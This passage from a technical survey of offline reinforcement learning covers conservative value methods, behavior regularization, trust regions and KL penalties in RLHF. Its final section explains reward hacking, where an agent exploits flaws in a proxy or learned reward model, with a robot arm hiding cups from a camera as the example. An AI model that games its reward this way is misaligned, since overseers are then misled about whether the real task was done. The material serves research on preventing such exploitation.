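Here π_β is the behavior policy. Suppose the logged controller lowers cups slowly 90 percent of the time and quickly 10 percent of the time, while the new policy and μ both choose each speed half the time. The ratio for quick lowering is 0.5/0.1 = 5, so its value falls by 4α. The ratio for slow lowering is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, so its value rises by 0.44α. The average value under the new policy falls by 1.78α.

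CQL can therefore overestimate the value of a common action while still underestimating the value of the policy as a whole. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough α, the policy's estimated value is a lower bound on its true value. Their proofs cover tables, linear functions and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general. On Hopper's medium data, CQL's prediction was 7.5 below the true return, while that of a version that only pushed values down was 157 below. Raising the values of recorded actions makes the bound much tighter, but it no longer holds for each action separately.

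They also show that CQL amounts to maximizing the return estimated from the logs, minus a penalty on the ratio between the new policy and the behavior policy. In Buckman and colleagues' terms, this is a distance penalty, so it does not shrink as records accumulate if α is fixed.

CQL still did much better than the earlier methods in the original comparison. It scored 61.2 and 53.7 on two medium-sized mazes that required stitching, while no earlier method scored above 8 on either. A crude penalty that reliably applies to unseen actions can be more useful than a refined one that often misses them.

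### Learning without unseen actions

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces *implicit Q-learning*, or IQL, which avoids the problem by never computing the value of an unseen action during training. An agent can safely learn the value of the behavior policy by using the next action in the logs as a′, but this value only measures how well the old controller did. To improve on that controller, the agent needs the value of the best actions in the data, which IQL estimates with a second network, V(s).

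IQL trains V and Q with two losses:

loss for V = average of w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))², where w = τ if Q(s, a) ≥ V(s) and 1 − τ otherwise

loss for Q = average of (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²

With τ = 0.5, the first loss makes V(s) the ordinary average of the recorded actions' values. A higher τ gives more weight to the actions with values above V(s), so V(s) moves towards the best of them. This weighted average is called an *expectile*. Suppose a state has three equally common recorded grips, worth 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. V is then 0.5 at τ = 0.5, 0.79 at τ = 0.9 and 0.89 at τ = 0.99. V never exceeds 0.9, however close τ gets to 1, even if the Q-network gives an unseen grip a value of 100.

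Using two losses keeps the value of an action separate from luck in its outcome. If a risky grip sometimes leads to an excellent next state, taking an upper expectile over its outcomes would make the grip look excellent. The loss for Q therefore averages over an action's outcomes, and only the loss for V favors the better actions.

IQL then trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))), which gives better actions more weight. The policy may still produce an unseen action when it runs, because a neural network generalizes from the actions it imitates. But this can't inflate the value estimates, because the policy isn't used to train them.

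IQL's caution comes from leaving unseen actions out of the targets, not from lowering uncertain values. The arm picked up the upside-down cup only once, and that single success can determine the value of the state. *UNIQ* (2026) addresses this by training several value networks and subtracting a multiple of their disagreement from an estimate at τ = 0.7.

On nine datasets for walkers and runners, IQL scored a total of 692.4, close to CQL's 698.5. On six mazes it scored 378.0 against CQL's 303.6, and trained in 20 minutes instead of 80. A method that learned the behavior policy's values and then improved the policy only once scored 125.3 on the mazes. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate why it did worse with a small U-shaped maze whose data contained one optimal route and 99 random ones. Under the behavior policy, values fell quickly with distance from the goal because most routes wandered.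 IQL propagated the goal's value back along the optimal route and recovered nearly the right values.

Two recent methods also change the target without simply lowering it. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses a′ with a second policy that favors actions with a high lower bound on their value. The main policy still decides how the agent acts. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* builds its targets from several logged steps instead of one. This brings the values closer to those of the behavior policy and is meant to reduce the excessive pessimism of methods such as CQL.

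### Conservative values for simulated data

The value-based methods so far train only on recorded states. In *COMBO* (2021), Yu, Kumar and colleagues extend CQL to the states that a world model generates. COMBO trains a model on the logs, runs the policy in it for short rollouts, and then trains Q with

loss = β · [ average Q(s, a) over simulated pairs − average Q(s, a) over recorded pairs ] + ½ · average of (Q(s, a) − target)² over a mixture of both

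CQL could lower the value of throwing a cup from a recorded position. COMBO can also lower the values of the states and actions that follow the throw in simulation. Where simulated state-action pairs closely match recorded ones, COMBO's upward and downward adjustments largely cancel. COMBO is therefore most pessimistic about pairs that the policy visits in the model but that rarely appear in the logs.

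COMBO doesn't need the models to disagree where they are wrong, and Yu and colleagues found that they often didn't. It had the highest score on 9 of 12 D4RL datasets in the original comparison. But an engineer has to choose β and the share of real data in the mixture, and *COMBO* acknowledges that there was no method that worked across datasets for making such choices from the logs.

### When a perfect model makes the agent worse

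COMBO's designers treated model error and value error as parts of the same problem, but a later experiment separated them. If penalties for model disagreement work by protecting agents from model errors, an agent with a perfect model should do at least as well without the penalties. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and leaving the rest of the training procedure unchanged.

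They used MOBILE, which penalizes disagreement between the value targets computed under different models. With the true dynamics there is only one correct prediction, so the penalty is zero. The penalties in MOPO and MOReL would also be zero, leaving the same basic algorithm, so the results apply to this whole family of methods. The table also includes RAVL, their proposed remedy.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
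|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
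| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

MOBILE's average score across the nine datasets fell from 96.7 to 38.5 when it was given a perfect model. Two of the three HalfCheetah scores barely changed, but the agent lost more than 90 percent of its score on each of the three Walker2d datasets.

Short rollouts cause this. Suppose these methods simulate five steps at a time from recorded states, and the arm needs at least five steps to get from any recorded state to the far corner of the table. A simulated run can then reach the corner only on its last step. The targets for steps into the corner use the Q-values of actions there, but training never directly updates those Q-values because the data contains no steps that start in the corner.

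Sims and colleagues call such a state *edge-of-reach*. In a deterministic model with rollouts of k steps, some policy can reach the state at step k, but no policy can reach it earlier. If the network overestimates the corner's value, the policy learns to go there. More rollouts then end in the corner, but none continues past it. An error of ε at the last state adds γ^(k−t)·ε to the value at step t. With k = 5 and γ = 0.99, about 96 percent of the error reaches step 1. Raising the values of the earlier states can also raise the network's estimate for the corner, which raises the targets again.

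Unseen actions cause the same problem when an agent learns from logs alone. The world model lets the agent try new actions in familiar states, but cutting the rollouts short leaves new states where it can't try any actions.

This failure is consistent with the theorem behind MOPO. With a perfect model and no penalty, the return in the model is the true return, so the theorem's first two premises hold. But the theorem also assumes that the planner finds the policy with the highest penalized return, and here it does not. The theorem is about complete runs in the model, while the algorithm generates only short pieces of these runs and estimates the return from the rest with Q-values.

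### Checking the explanation

The Q-values and rewards in the learned models are further evidence against model error. Without a penalty, Q-values on Walker2d's medium-expert data grew beyond 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, the agent would have to earn about 10⁸ per step to justify such values, but its rewards in the learned model averaged only 3.96 per step, the same as under the true dynamics. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the model's rewards were also close to the true ones and slightly lower. Since the models were not inflating the rewards, the explosion had to come from the value estimates.

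Sims and colleagues tested this directly in a small two-dimensional world. The agent starts somewhere in a central square, and each action moves it by a chosen distance and direction. They used the true dynamics but cut the rollouts from 30 steps to 10. The agent improved at first, but then its Q-values grew without limit and its performance collapsed. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward.

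They then repeated the training but inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states. This changed the values at only 0.4 percent of all states used in training, and the agent learned successfully, so wrong values at the edge had caused the failure in this world. The intervention is impractical because it requires knowing the correct values. For D4RL, the argument rests on the swapped models, the exploding Q-values and the success of the remedy.

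That remedy, RAVL (reach-aware value learning), drops the penalty on model disagreement and takes the minimum over several Q-networks:

target for every network = r + γ · minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

This is SAC-N's rule without the randomness bonus, and RAVL also uses EDAC's diversity term. But the rule penalizes different things in logged and simulated data. Logged actions come from the old controller, so the Q-networks' estimates differ most for the new policy's actions. Simulated actions come from the current policy or a recent version of it, so the networks have been trained on them, and their estimates differ mainly for states from which no rollout continues. RAVL can therefore let the policy move far from the logged behavior, as long as it stays in states from which rollouts continue.

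With the true dynamics, RAVL averaged 96.0 over the nine datasets, compared with MOBILE's 38.5. Sims and colleagues retuned the weight of RAVL's diversity term for this test. MOBILE could not be retuned in the same way because its penalty is zero with the true dynamics, so changing the penalty's weight has no effect. With learned models, over twelve datasets that also include random data, RAVL averaged 77.3, MOBILE 80.0, and EDAC, which uses no world model, 76.0. RAVL is therefore not clearly better than the best model-based methods on the usual benchmark, but it has the advantage of still working when the model improves.

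### A penalty that works for another reason

The experiment with the true dynamics suggests that penalties for model disagreement raised scores on D4RL by keeping agents away from states with untrained values. Researchers had taken the higher scores as evidence that the penalties protected agents from model errors. States at the end of a rollout, where values can be untrained, tend to be far from the data, and learned models also disagree more there. A penalty on disagreement would therefore steer the agent away from these states even if the model's predictions there were good enough.

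Sims and colleagues found that MOPO's penalty correlated with the variance of RAVL's Q-networks, at 0.49 on one Hopper dataset, 0.43 on one Walker2d dataset and 0.27 on one HalfCheetah dataset. These correlations are modest, so the two penalties are far from interchangeable. The stronger evidence is that removing all model error, and the penalty with it, made most agents much worse.

A good score therefore doesn't show that a penalty satisfies the premise that justifies it. An engineer who trusted the original explanation might improve the world model, see the disagreement shrink, and be surprised when the agent started to fail. Value pessimism and longer rollouts each help protect against this.

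The result also doesn't cover every model-based method, since Sims and colleagues did not test COMBO. They expect it to fail with an accurate model as well, because its theory assumes rollouts of unlimited length. But COMBO's penalty does not depend on uncertainty about the model, so an accurate model would not reduce it to zero.

Neural network training may cause some overestimation even when data are plentiful. According to *A Tutorial* (2025), agents that can try actions as they learn also overestimate unfamiliar ones. This helps them explore, but it can make their networks' weights grow so large that the networks can no longer learn. Normalizing a network's features or periodically resetting the network may replace some of the usual restraints on value estimates.

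Sims and colleagues stress that learned models on the main benchmarks were already very accurate, so the edge-of-reach problem dominated there. In other tasks model error may matter too, and lowering the values of edge states does not correct a model that falsely predicts that a cup stays in the gripper. On a benchmark where agents learn from images, Sims and colleagues kept the penalty for model disagreement alongside the minimum over Q-networks, because performance was better with both. The combination averaged 37.6 over eight datasets, compared with 35.5 for the same algorithm without the minimum, but it did worse on both medium-replay datasets.

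## Staying close to the policy that produced the data

An agent can limit how far its policy departs from the behavior policy instead of lowering its value estimates. This approach is called behavior regularization and has two main forms. *Distribution matching*, the density constraint described earlier, keeps the action probabilities close to those in the data, while a support constraint only rules out actions that the behavior policy rarely or never takes.

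### A good action that the old policy rarely took

Suppose in one state, the old controller used the best grip 5 percent of the time and its usual grip the other 95 percent. The best grip earns 1 on average and the usual grip earns 0.5, and the logs contain enough records to establish both averages. Copying the controller earns 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525 on average.

A common measure for distribution matching is the *KL divergence*, the average of ln(π(a|s)/π_β(a|s)) over the actions that the new policy π takes, where π_β is the behavior policy. A policy that always uses the best grip has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.05), or about 3. If the agent maximizes its expected reward minus α times the KL divergence, its best policy is

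π(a|s) proportional to π_β(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/α)

A support constraint with threshold ε instead allows any policy that uses only actions with π_β(a|s) ≥ ε. The results are very different:

| Rule | Use of the best grip | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the controller | 5% | 0.525 |
| KL penalty, α = 1 | 8% | 0.54 |
| KL penalty, α = 0.1 | 89% | 0.94 |
| Support constraint, ε = 1% | 100% | 1 |
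| Support constraint, ε = 10% | 0% | 0.5 |

With the support constraint, the agent earns the full reward if the threshold is below 5 percent, but does worse than copying if the threshold is higher. The constraint also protects less against a wrong value estimate than a KL penalty does. If the rare grip earned 0, an agent with a 1 percent threshold would earn nothing, while one with a KL penalty of α = 1 would earn 0.46.

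In their 2019 analysis of errors in offline Q-learning, Kumar and colleagues proved a bound that captures this trade-off. Let Π be the set of policies that the constraint allows. After many rounds of training, the average error in value is at most

[γ / (1 − γ)²] · [ C(Π) · δ + ((1 − γ)/γ) · B(Π) ]

C(Π) measures how far the allowed policies can drift from the states in the data, and δ is the average training error on the data under the worst allowed policy. B(Π) measures how much value the agent loses because the constraint excludes better policies. Allowing more policies raises C(Π) and lowers B(Π). In an experiment on a small grid, an unconstrained agent spread large errors from rarely visited regions, while an agent confined to the behavior policy had small errors but a poor policy. A constraint between these extremes worked best.

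### Restricting the choice of actions: BCQ and BEAR

*Batch-constrained deep Q-learning*, or BCQ, is the method that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed alongside their account of extrapolation error. They train a generative neural network G on the logs to propose actions like those recorded in similar states. The agent draws n proposals, adjusts each one slightly, and takes the adjusted action with the highest Q-value:

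π(s) = the action aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ) with the highest Q-value, where a₁, …, aₙ come from G(s)

A second network chooses the adjustment ξ, which must stay between −Φ and Φ. BCQ is imitation with one proposal and Φ = 0, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of proposals and Φ increase. If G proposes each grip exactly as often as the controller used it, ten proposals include the best grip 40 percent of the time, and a hundred include it 99.4 percent of the time.

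Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in finite environments without randomness, a simple version of BCQ that only considers recorded actions does at least as well as the behavior policy from any state in the data. With neural networks, BCQ matched or beat the behavior policy on every task they tried. It did much better than the behavior policy on one dataset, which came from an expert whose actions were random 30 percent of the time and noisy the rest.

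Other tests were less favorable. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when the data came from a single behavior policy, existing offline methods failed to outperform it. Kumar and colleagues found that BCQ often scored about the same as imitation on data from a partly trained policy.

Their own method, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), aims for a support constraint. It maximizes the lowest of several Q-values while keeping the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, below 0.05 on average:

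MMD² = average k(x, x′) − 2 · average k(x, y) + average k(y, y′)

Here x and x′ are actions from the new policy, y and y′ are actions from the behavior policy, and k is a similarity score that falls as the distance between two actions grows. BEAR can compute this from samples, without estimating probabilities.

The exact MMD, however, is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it measures how closely they match. Kumar and colleagues rely on how the MMD behaves when it is estimated from few samples. In their simulations, this estimate was about the same as if the behavior policy had used every action in its support equally often. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the case for this approximation is largely empirical, and reports unstable training on some narrow datasets.

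### Penalizing distance: BRAC and TD3+BC

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a common framework for testing these design choices. In BRAC (behavior regularized actor critic), the agent subtracts a penalty α·D(s), where D is any measure of the distance between the new policy and the behavior policy in state s. The penalty can enter in two places:

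value target = r + γ · [ Q(s′, a′) − α·D(s′) ]

policy objective = average of [ Q(s, a) − α·D(s) ]

One version of BRAC penalizes only the policy objective. The other also penalizes the value target, so an action loses value if it leads to states where the policy departs from the data. Penalizing both usually worked slightly better but was somewhat more sensitive to its settings.

When Wu and colleagues ran BEAR with its recommended limit on the MMD, the policy almost never satisfied the constraint. BEAR raises the weight on the MMD whenever the policy exceeds the limit, so the weight kept growing and the method in effect applied a large penalty. A fixed weight worked slightly better.

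Wu and colleagues also found no consistent difference between MMD, KL divergence and Wasserstein distance, and no clear benefit from measures designed for support constraints. Kumar and colleagues had found KL divergence worse than MMD on medium-quality data, even after tuning. Wu and colleagues warn that reusing settings tuned for MMD makes KL divergence look worse than it is. They suggest that support constraints didn't help because noise in the old policy varies the states more than the actions at any one state. They think support constraints may still make a difference in problems with few states, such as the choice between two grips.

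*BRAC+* (2021) proves that, under mild assumptions, Q-values can diverge even when the policy updates penalize distance from the policy that produced the data. It therefore adds a term to the training loss to limit the slope of the Q-function.

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a much simpler method. They took TD3, a standard algorithm for agents that can practice, and added an imitation term (*behavior cloning*, or BC). The policy π gives a single action π(s) in each state and maximizes

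average over the records of [ λ·Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² ], with λ = 2.5 / average |Q(s, a)|

Dividing by the average size of the Q-values keeps the balance between reward and imitation the same even if someone multiplies all the rewards by ten. The only other change was to rescale the recorded states to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Over 15 D4RL datasets for walkers and runners, TD3+BC scored a total of 979.3, compared with 764.3 for conservative Q-learning and 595.3 for imitation. It trained in 39 minutes, while conservative Q-learning took over four hours. Changing the constant from 2.5 to 1, which gives more weight to imitation, or to 4, which gives more weight to the Q-values, lowered the score on some tasks.

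The squared distance in TD3+BC pulls the policy towards the average recorded action, which may not appear in the data. If the gripper closed at 1 centimeter a second in 95 percent of similar states and at 5 in the rest, the imitation term alone would pull the policy towards 1.2 centimeters a second.

A distance penalty also keeps the agent close to poor behavior in the data. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) remove every recorded run whose average reward is below the dataset's average, then train on the rest. They report that BEAR, TD3+BC and implicit Q-learning perform better with the filtered data than with the full data. But the filter discards records that might have shown the agent which actions to avoid, and when outcomes are random, it also favors runs that were merely lucky.

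### Collapsing variance in the fitted behavior policy

Fujimoto and Gu also list earlier results for the version of BRAC that penalizes only the policy. On expert data for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, plain imitation scored 105.2, 111.5 and 56.0. This version of BRAC scored 3.8, 6.6 and −0.2, about as badly as a random policy, although it was meant to stay close to the expert.

Poor tuning may explain this, since Wu and colleagues found that settings mattered more than almost any other choice. Another possible cause is the estimate of the behavior policy. Calculating a KL divergence requires the probability of each action under π_β, but the logs record only the actions, so engineers usually estimate the probabilities with a neural network. For each state, the network gives a normal distribution over actions with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀.

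Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied agents that start from demonstrations and then practice. They found that the fitted variance σ₀² was small near the demonstrations and collapsed almost to zero elsewhere. Training only makes the network fit the demonstrated actions, so nothing ensures a wide spread in states that the expert never visited. If the new policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

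KL divergence = ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − ½

Suppose the two means differ by 0.5 and σ is 0.1. The KL divergence is about 2 if σ₀² is 0.1, but about 128 if σ₀² is 0.001. The pull towards μ₀ also becomes a hundred times as strong. The agent therefore has to copy the fitted policy most closely far from the demonstrations, where that policy is least reliable.

To test whether the small variance caused the trouble, Rudner and colleagues held the mean of the behavior policy fixed and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance fell, the penalties and gradients exploded, training became unstable, and returns stagnated or collapsed.

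Their remedy is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose predicted variance grows with distance from its data. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the agent reached a 90 percent success rate within 100,000 steps of practice, about a quarter of what the best earlier method needed. They then compared behavior policies that had the same mean and differed only in how the variance was estimated. Nearly all attempts succeeded with the Gaussian process, while the success rate never exceeded 20 percent with the neural network methods, including ensembles. Setting a minimum variance was not enough to prevent these failures, since all the network-based policies had one of about 0.01.

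Using a Gaussian process slows training. With 15,000 demonstrated steps on HalfCheetah, each round took 47 seconds instead of 12. But a single 1,000-step demonstration worked just as well as all fifteen, and with it a round took 16 seconds.

### Copying the old policy where records are few

An engineer who still has the old controller can look up its action probabilities and does not need to fit them. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, use this in a method called SPIBB. It works as follows:

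1. Count the records of each state-action pair.
2. If a pair has fewer than N records, give the action the same probability as under the old policy.
3. Put all the remaining probability on the well-documented action with the highest estimated value.

If the arm visited the state 1,000 times, the best grip has about 50 records, and with N = 10, SPIBB can use it every time. After 100 visits, the grip has about five records, which is below N, so SPIBB keeps using it 5 percent of the time. The constraint therefore loosens as data accumulate, unlike a distance penalty with a fixed weight.

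SPIBB also keeps using a rarely tried grip even when its few records look bad. Laroche and colleagues describe a variant that may use rarely tried actions less often than the old policy did, but never more often. The variant loses the theoretical guarantee, but in their experiments it was even safer than the original and earned more reward in most cases.

The guarantee applies when there are finitely many states S and actions A. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true return falls short of the old policy's by at most

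ζ = [4·V_max / (1 − γ)] · √( (2/N) · ln(2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ) ) − (predicted improvement)

V_max is the largest possible return, and the predicted improvement is the difference between the two policies' returns in a model estimated from the data. The first test used a five-by-five grid with four actions and γ = 0.95. On this grid, if V_max is 1 and δ is 0.05, the first term falls to 0.1 only when N is about 33 million. At N = 10, the value *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used in its experiments, the term is about 181, so the bound guarantees nothing and the case for SPIBB at such settings rests on experiments.

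### Trust regions

Trust regions address a different problem, which arises when an agent can practice during training. The agent runs its current policy, collects data, updates the policy and repeats. Each batch of data describes the states that the latest policy visits, so an update that changes the policy too much can make the data misleading before the agent collects more.

The *advantage* A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better action a is than the current policy's average in state s. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, predict the return of a new policy from the old policy's advantages:

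L(π_new) = J(π_old) + Σ over s of ρ_old(s) · Σ over a of π_new(a|s) · A_old(s, a)

ρ_old(s) is the discounted number of times that the old policy visits s. The prediction ignores the fact that the new policy will visit different states. In 2002, Kakade and Langford had limited this error for a method called *conservative policy iteration*, which follows the old policy with probability 1 − α and an improved one with probability α. Schulman and colleagues extended their result to any new policy:

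J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − [ 4γ·A_max / (1 − γ)² ] · α²

Here α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and A_max is the size of the largest advantage. The predicted gain is proportional to α and the penalty to α², so a small enough step in a good direction always helps.

However, the bound guarantees improvement only for very small policy changes. Suppose γ = 0.99, A_max = 1, and the new policy switches to an action with an advantage of 0.5 in a fraction α of cases. The predicted gain is 50α and the penalty is 39,600α², so improvement is guaranteed only if α is below about 0.0013.

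Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a limit. Their practical method, TRPO, maximizes L while keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies below a chosen δ. This allows larger steps but no longer guarantees that each one improves the policy. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) shows that the average limit still bounds how much one update can reduce the return.

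### Whether clipping enforces the limit

*Proximal policy optimization*, or PPO, is a simpler successor that Schulman and others introduced in 2017. Let w be the ratio π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s). For each recorded action, PPO maximizes

min( w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range, and ε is often 0.2. At that setting, if an action has a positive advantage, raising its probability to more than 20 percent above its value under the old policy brings no further gain in the objective.

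This formula does not stop the ratio from rising past 1.2. Above that value, the record contributes no gradient, so it neither pushes the ratio higher nor pulls it back. Updates based on other records can still push the ratio higher, because one network controls the policy in every state.

A limit on the ratio doesn't limit KL divergence either, because the same ratio can correspond to very different divergences. With two possible actions, raising the probability of one from 5 to 6 percent gives a KL divergence of about 0.0009. Raising it from 80 to 96 percent gives about 0.18, nearly 200 times as much, although the ratio is 1.2 in both cases. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) analyzes this unevenness and adapts the clipping range to each state and action so that the KL divergence is the same throughout. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) instead takes a limit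 from the TRPO bound and applies it to the KL divergence in every state, a quantity that PPO's clipped objective doesn't calculate.

Recent work on language models returns to the same bound, with a prompt as the state and sometimes a complete answer as the action. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the bound to justify an explicit limit on the average KL divergence from the previous policy. It also notes that the guarantee holds for either direction of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the total variation version of the bound, and *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) applies the bound to language model agents.

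The bound supports limiting the divergence, but it does not show that clipping does so. If clipping applies separately to each token (the word or word fragment that the model produces at each step), longer answers leave more room for divergence because the ratios multiply. If every ratio in a 100-token answer is 1.2, the whole answer becomes about 80 million (1.2¹⁰⁰) times as probable.

### Moving and fixed anchors

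A trust region limits each update relative to the current policy, so the region moves with the policy. Suppose PPO raises the probability of a grip by 20 percent at each update. A grip that starts at 5 percent reaches 92 percent after 16 updates, although no single update exceeded the limit.

Learning in small steps suits an agent that can practice, because each new batch of data can correct the last update. An offline agent collects no new data to correct its updates, so many small steps can take it far from the logged data.

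Behavior regularization keeps the agent close to the behavior policy, which does not change during training. Fujimoto and colleagues describe BCQ as an offline counterpart of trust regions, in which the policy stays close to some combination of the policies that collected the data. A fixed reference policy limits how far the agent can move in total, however many updates it makes, but it can also keep the agent from switching to a better policy it has found. Engineers who train language models often use both a limit on each update and a penalty for distance from a fixed reference policy.

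### Close in actions, far apart in states

Even with a fixed anchor, a policy that nearly always acts like the old one can end up in very different states. The proof of the TRPO bound uses the fact that two policies at a total variation distance of α can be sampled jointly so that they choose the same action with probability 1 − α. If α is 0.1 at every step, the probability that they choose the same actions for 100 steps is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. For that probability to be one half, α would have to be about 0.007.

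Many departures from the old controller's behavior do no harm. For example, the arm may reach for a cup a little differently and still arrive at a familiar position. But if it knocks the cup over, it must then act in situations that the logs may not contain. Imitating the old controller doesn't help in a situation missing from the logs, because no one recorded what the controller would have done.

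Fujimoto and colleagues wanted BCQ to choose familiar actions that also lead to familiar states. BCQ pursues the second aim indirectly by giving more weight to the lower of two Q-values, which tend to disagree in unfamiliar states. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that limiting actions can be too strict compared with limiting states directly, especially when several policies produced the data. For example, if one of two controllers rarely used a certain grip, but the grip leads to a state that the other controller visited constantly, a robot arm could use it with little risk.

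Fujimoto and Gu ran each trained policy for ten episodes and compared the worst episode with the average. The gap was typically small for agents that had practiced in the environment, but surprisingly large for every offline method they tested, including TD3+BC. TD3+BC always chooses the same action in the same state, so randomness in the policy can't explain the gap. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the policy generalizes poorly when it reaches states missing from the data, because it never acts in the environment during training. A policy with a good average score may therefore fail badly in some runs.

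## When the reward or the reference policy is only an approximation

Staying close to a reference policy can also protect against a faulty reward. In the examples so far, the robot arm's logs recorded the true reward, and the errors were in predicting an action's results. But for many tasks, nobody can write down exactly what people want, so engineers optimize a *proxy reward*, a learned or hand-written substitute. This may lead to *reward hacking*, where the agent finds behavior that scores well on the proxy but badly on the true goal.

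Practice doesn't correct this kind of error. If a camera counts a cup as boxed whenever the gripper hides it from view, the arm receives the same false reward every time it hides a cup.

### A KL penalty on a learned reward

The best-known example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, a way of training language models. The state is a prompt and the action is an answer. Engineers first train the model to imitate good example answers, which they call supervised fine-tuning. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. Finally, the language model trains to maximize

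average over prompts x of [ average R̂(x, y) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

Here R̂ is the reward model's score for answer y, β sets the weight of the penalty, and π_ref is the reference policy. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the reference policy is often the supervised fine-tuned model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the trained policy near the answers the reward model was trained on. In practice, each token adds about β · (ln π − ln π_ref) to the penalty, while the reward model usually scores only the finished answer.

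This is the KL penalty of the previous section with a proxy reward in place of the Q-value, so the best policy again multiplies each reference probability by exp(R̂/β). Suppose an ordinary answer scores 1, and a strange answer that the reference policy gives one time in a thousand wrongly scores 5. The best policy gives the strange answer 0.7 percent of the time at β = 2, 5 percent at β = 1, and 75 percent at β = 0.5. These percentages would be the same if the strange answer deserved its score, because the penalty depends only on how unusual the answer is.

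### Which training recipes keep the penalty

Many recent recipes use GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. GRPO originally added a KL penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Several published recipes have since removed the penalty.

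*DAPO* (2025) dropped the penalty when training a model to solve mathematics problems through long chains of reasoning. It argued that such a model has to move far from its starting point, so the restriction isn't needed. Instead of a learned reward model, it used a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the correct one and −1 otherwise. *LORE* (2025), a recipe for judging how relevant search results are, dropped the penalty because the model had already learned the right format and the constraint would limit its search for better reasoning. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removing the penalty common practice and reports that doing so caused neither over-optimization nor instability.

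Others keep the penalty but vary its strength. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) found that the best strength depends on the subject, and that a weak penalty or none could work better in mathematics. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a coefficient of only 0.001 to train a model to search the web. Without the penalty, the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, drifted from 0.72 to 1.12. With it, entropy rose to 0.94 while results on held-out questions improved. Chang, Cheng and colleagues left training against a learned reward model until last, so that the policy had less time to exploit the reward model's errors.

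Experiments on learned reward models still tend to use the penalty. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the penalty coefficients for four small language models ranged from 0.005 to 0.1. For two of these models, zero was among the candidate values, but tuning led to a nonzero coefficient.

The clearest cases for dropping the penalty therefore come from tasks where a program can check the answer. A checkable reward leaves less to exploit, but a reference policy can still be useful. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with β = 0, the objective no longer refers to the original model, so training may erase abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

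A KL term can also be the whole training objective, with no proxy reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains more than ten specialist models and then trains one final model to match them, using KL divergence from the specialists as the loss.

### A proxy that correlates with the true reward

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) asked how a proxy must relate to the true reward for this kind of penalty to work. Their *base policy* serves as the reference policy. A proxy is *correlated* if its correlation c with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

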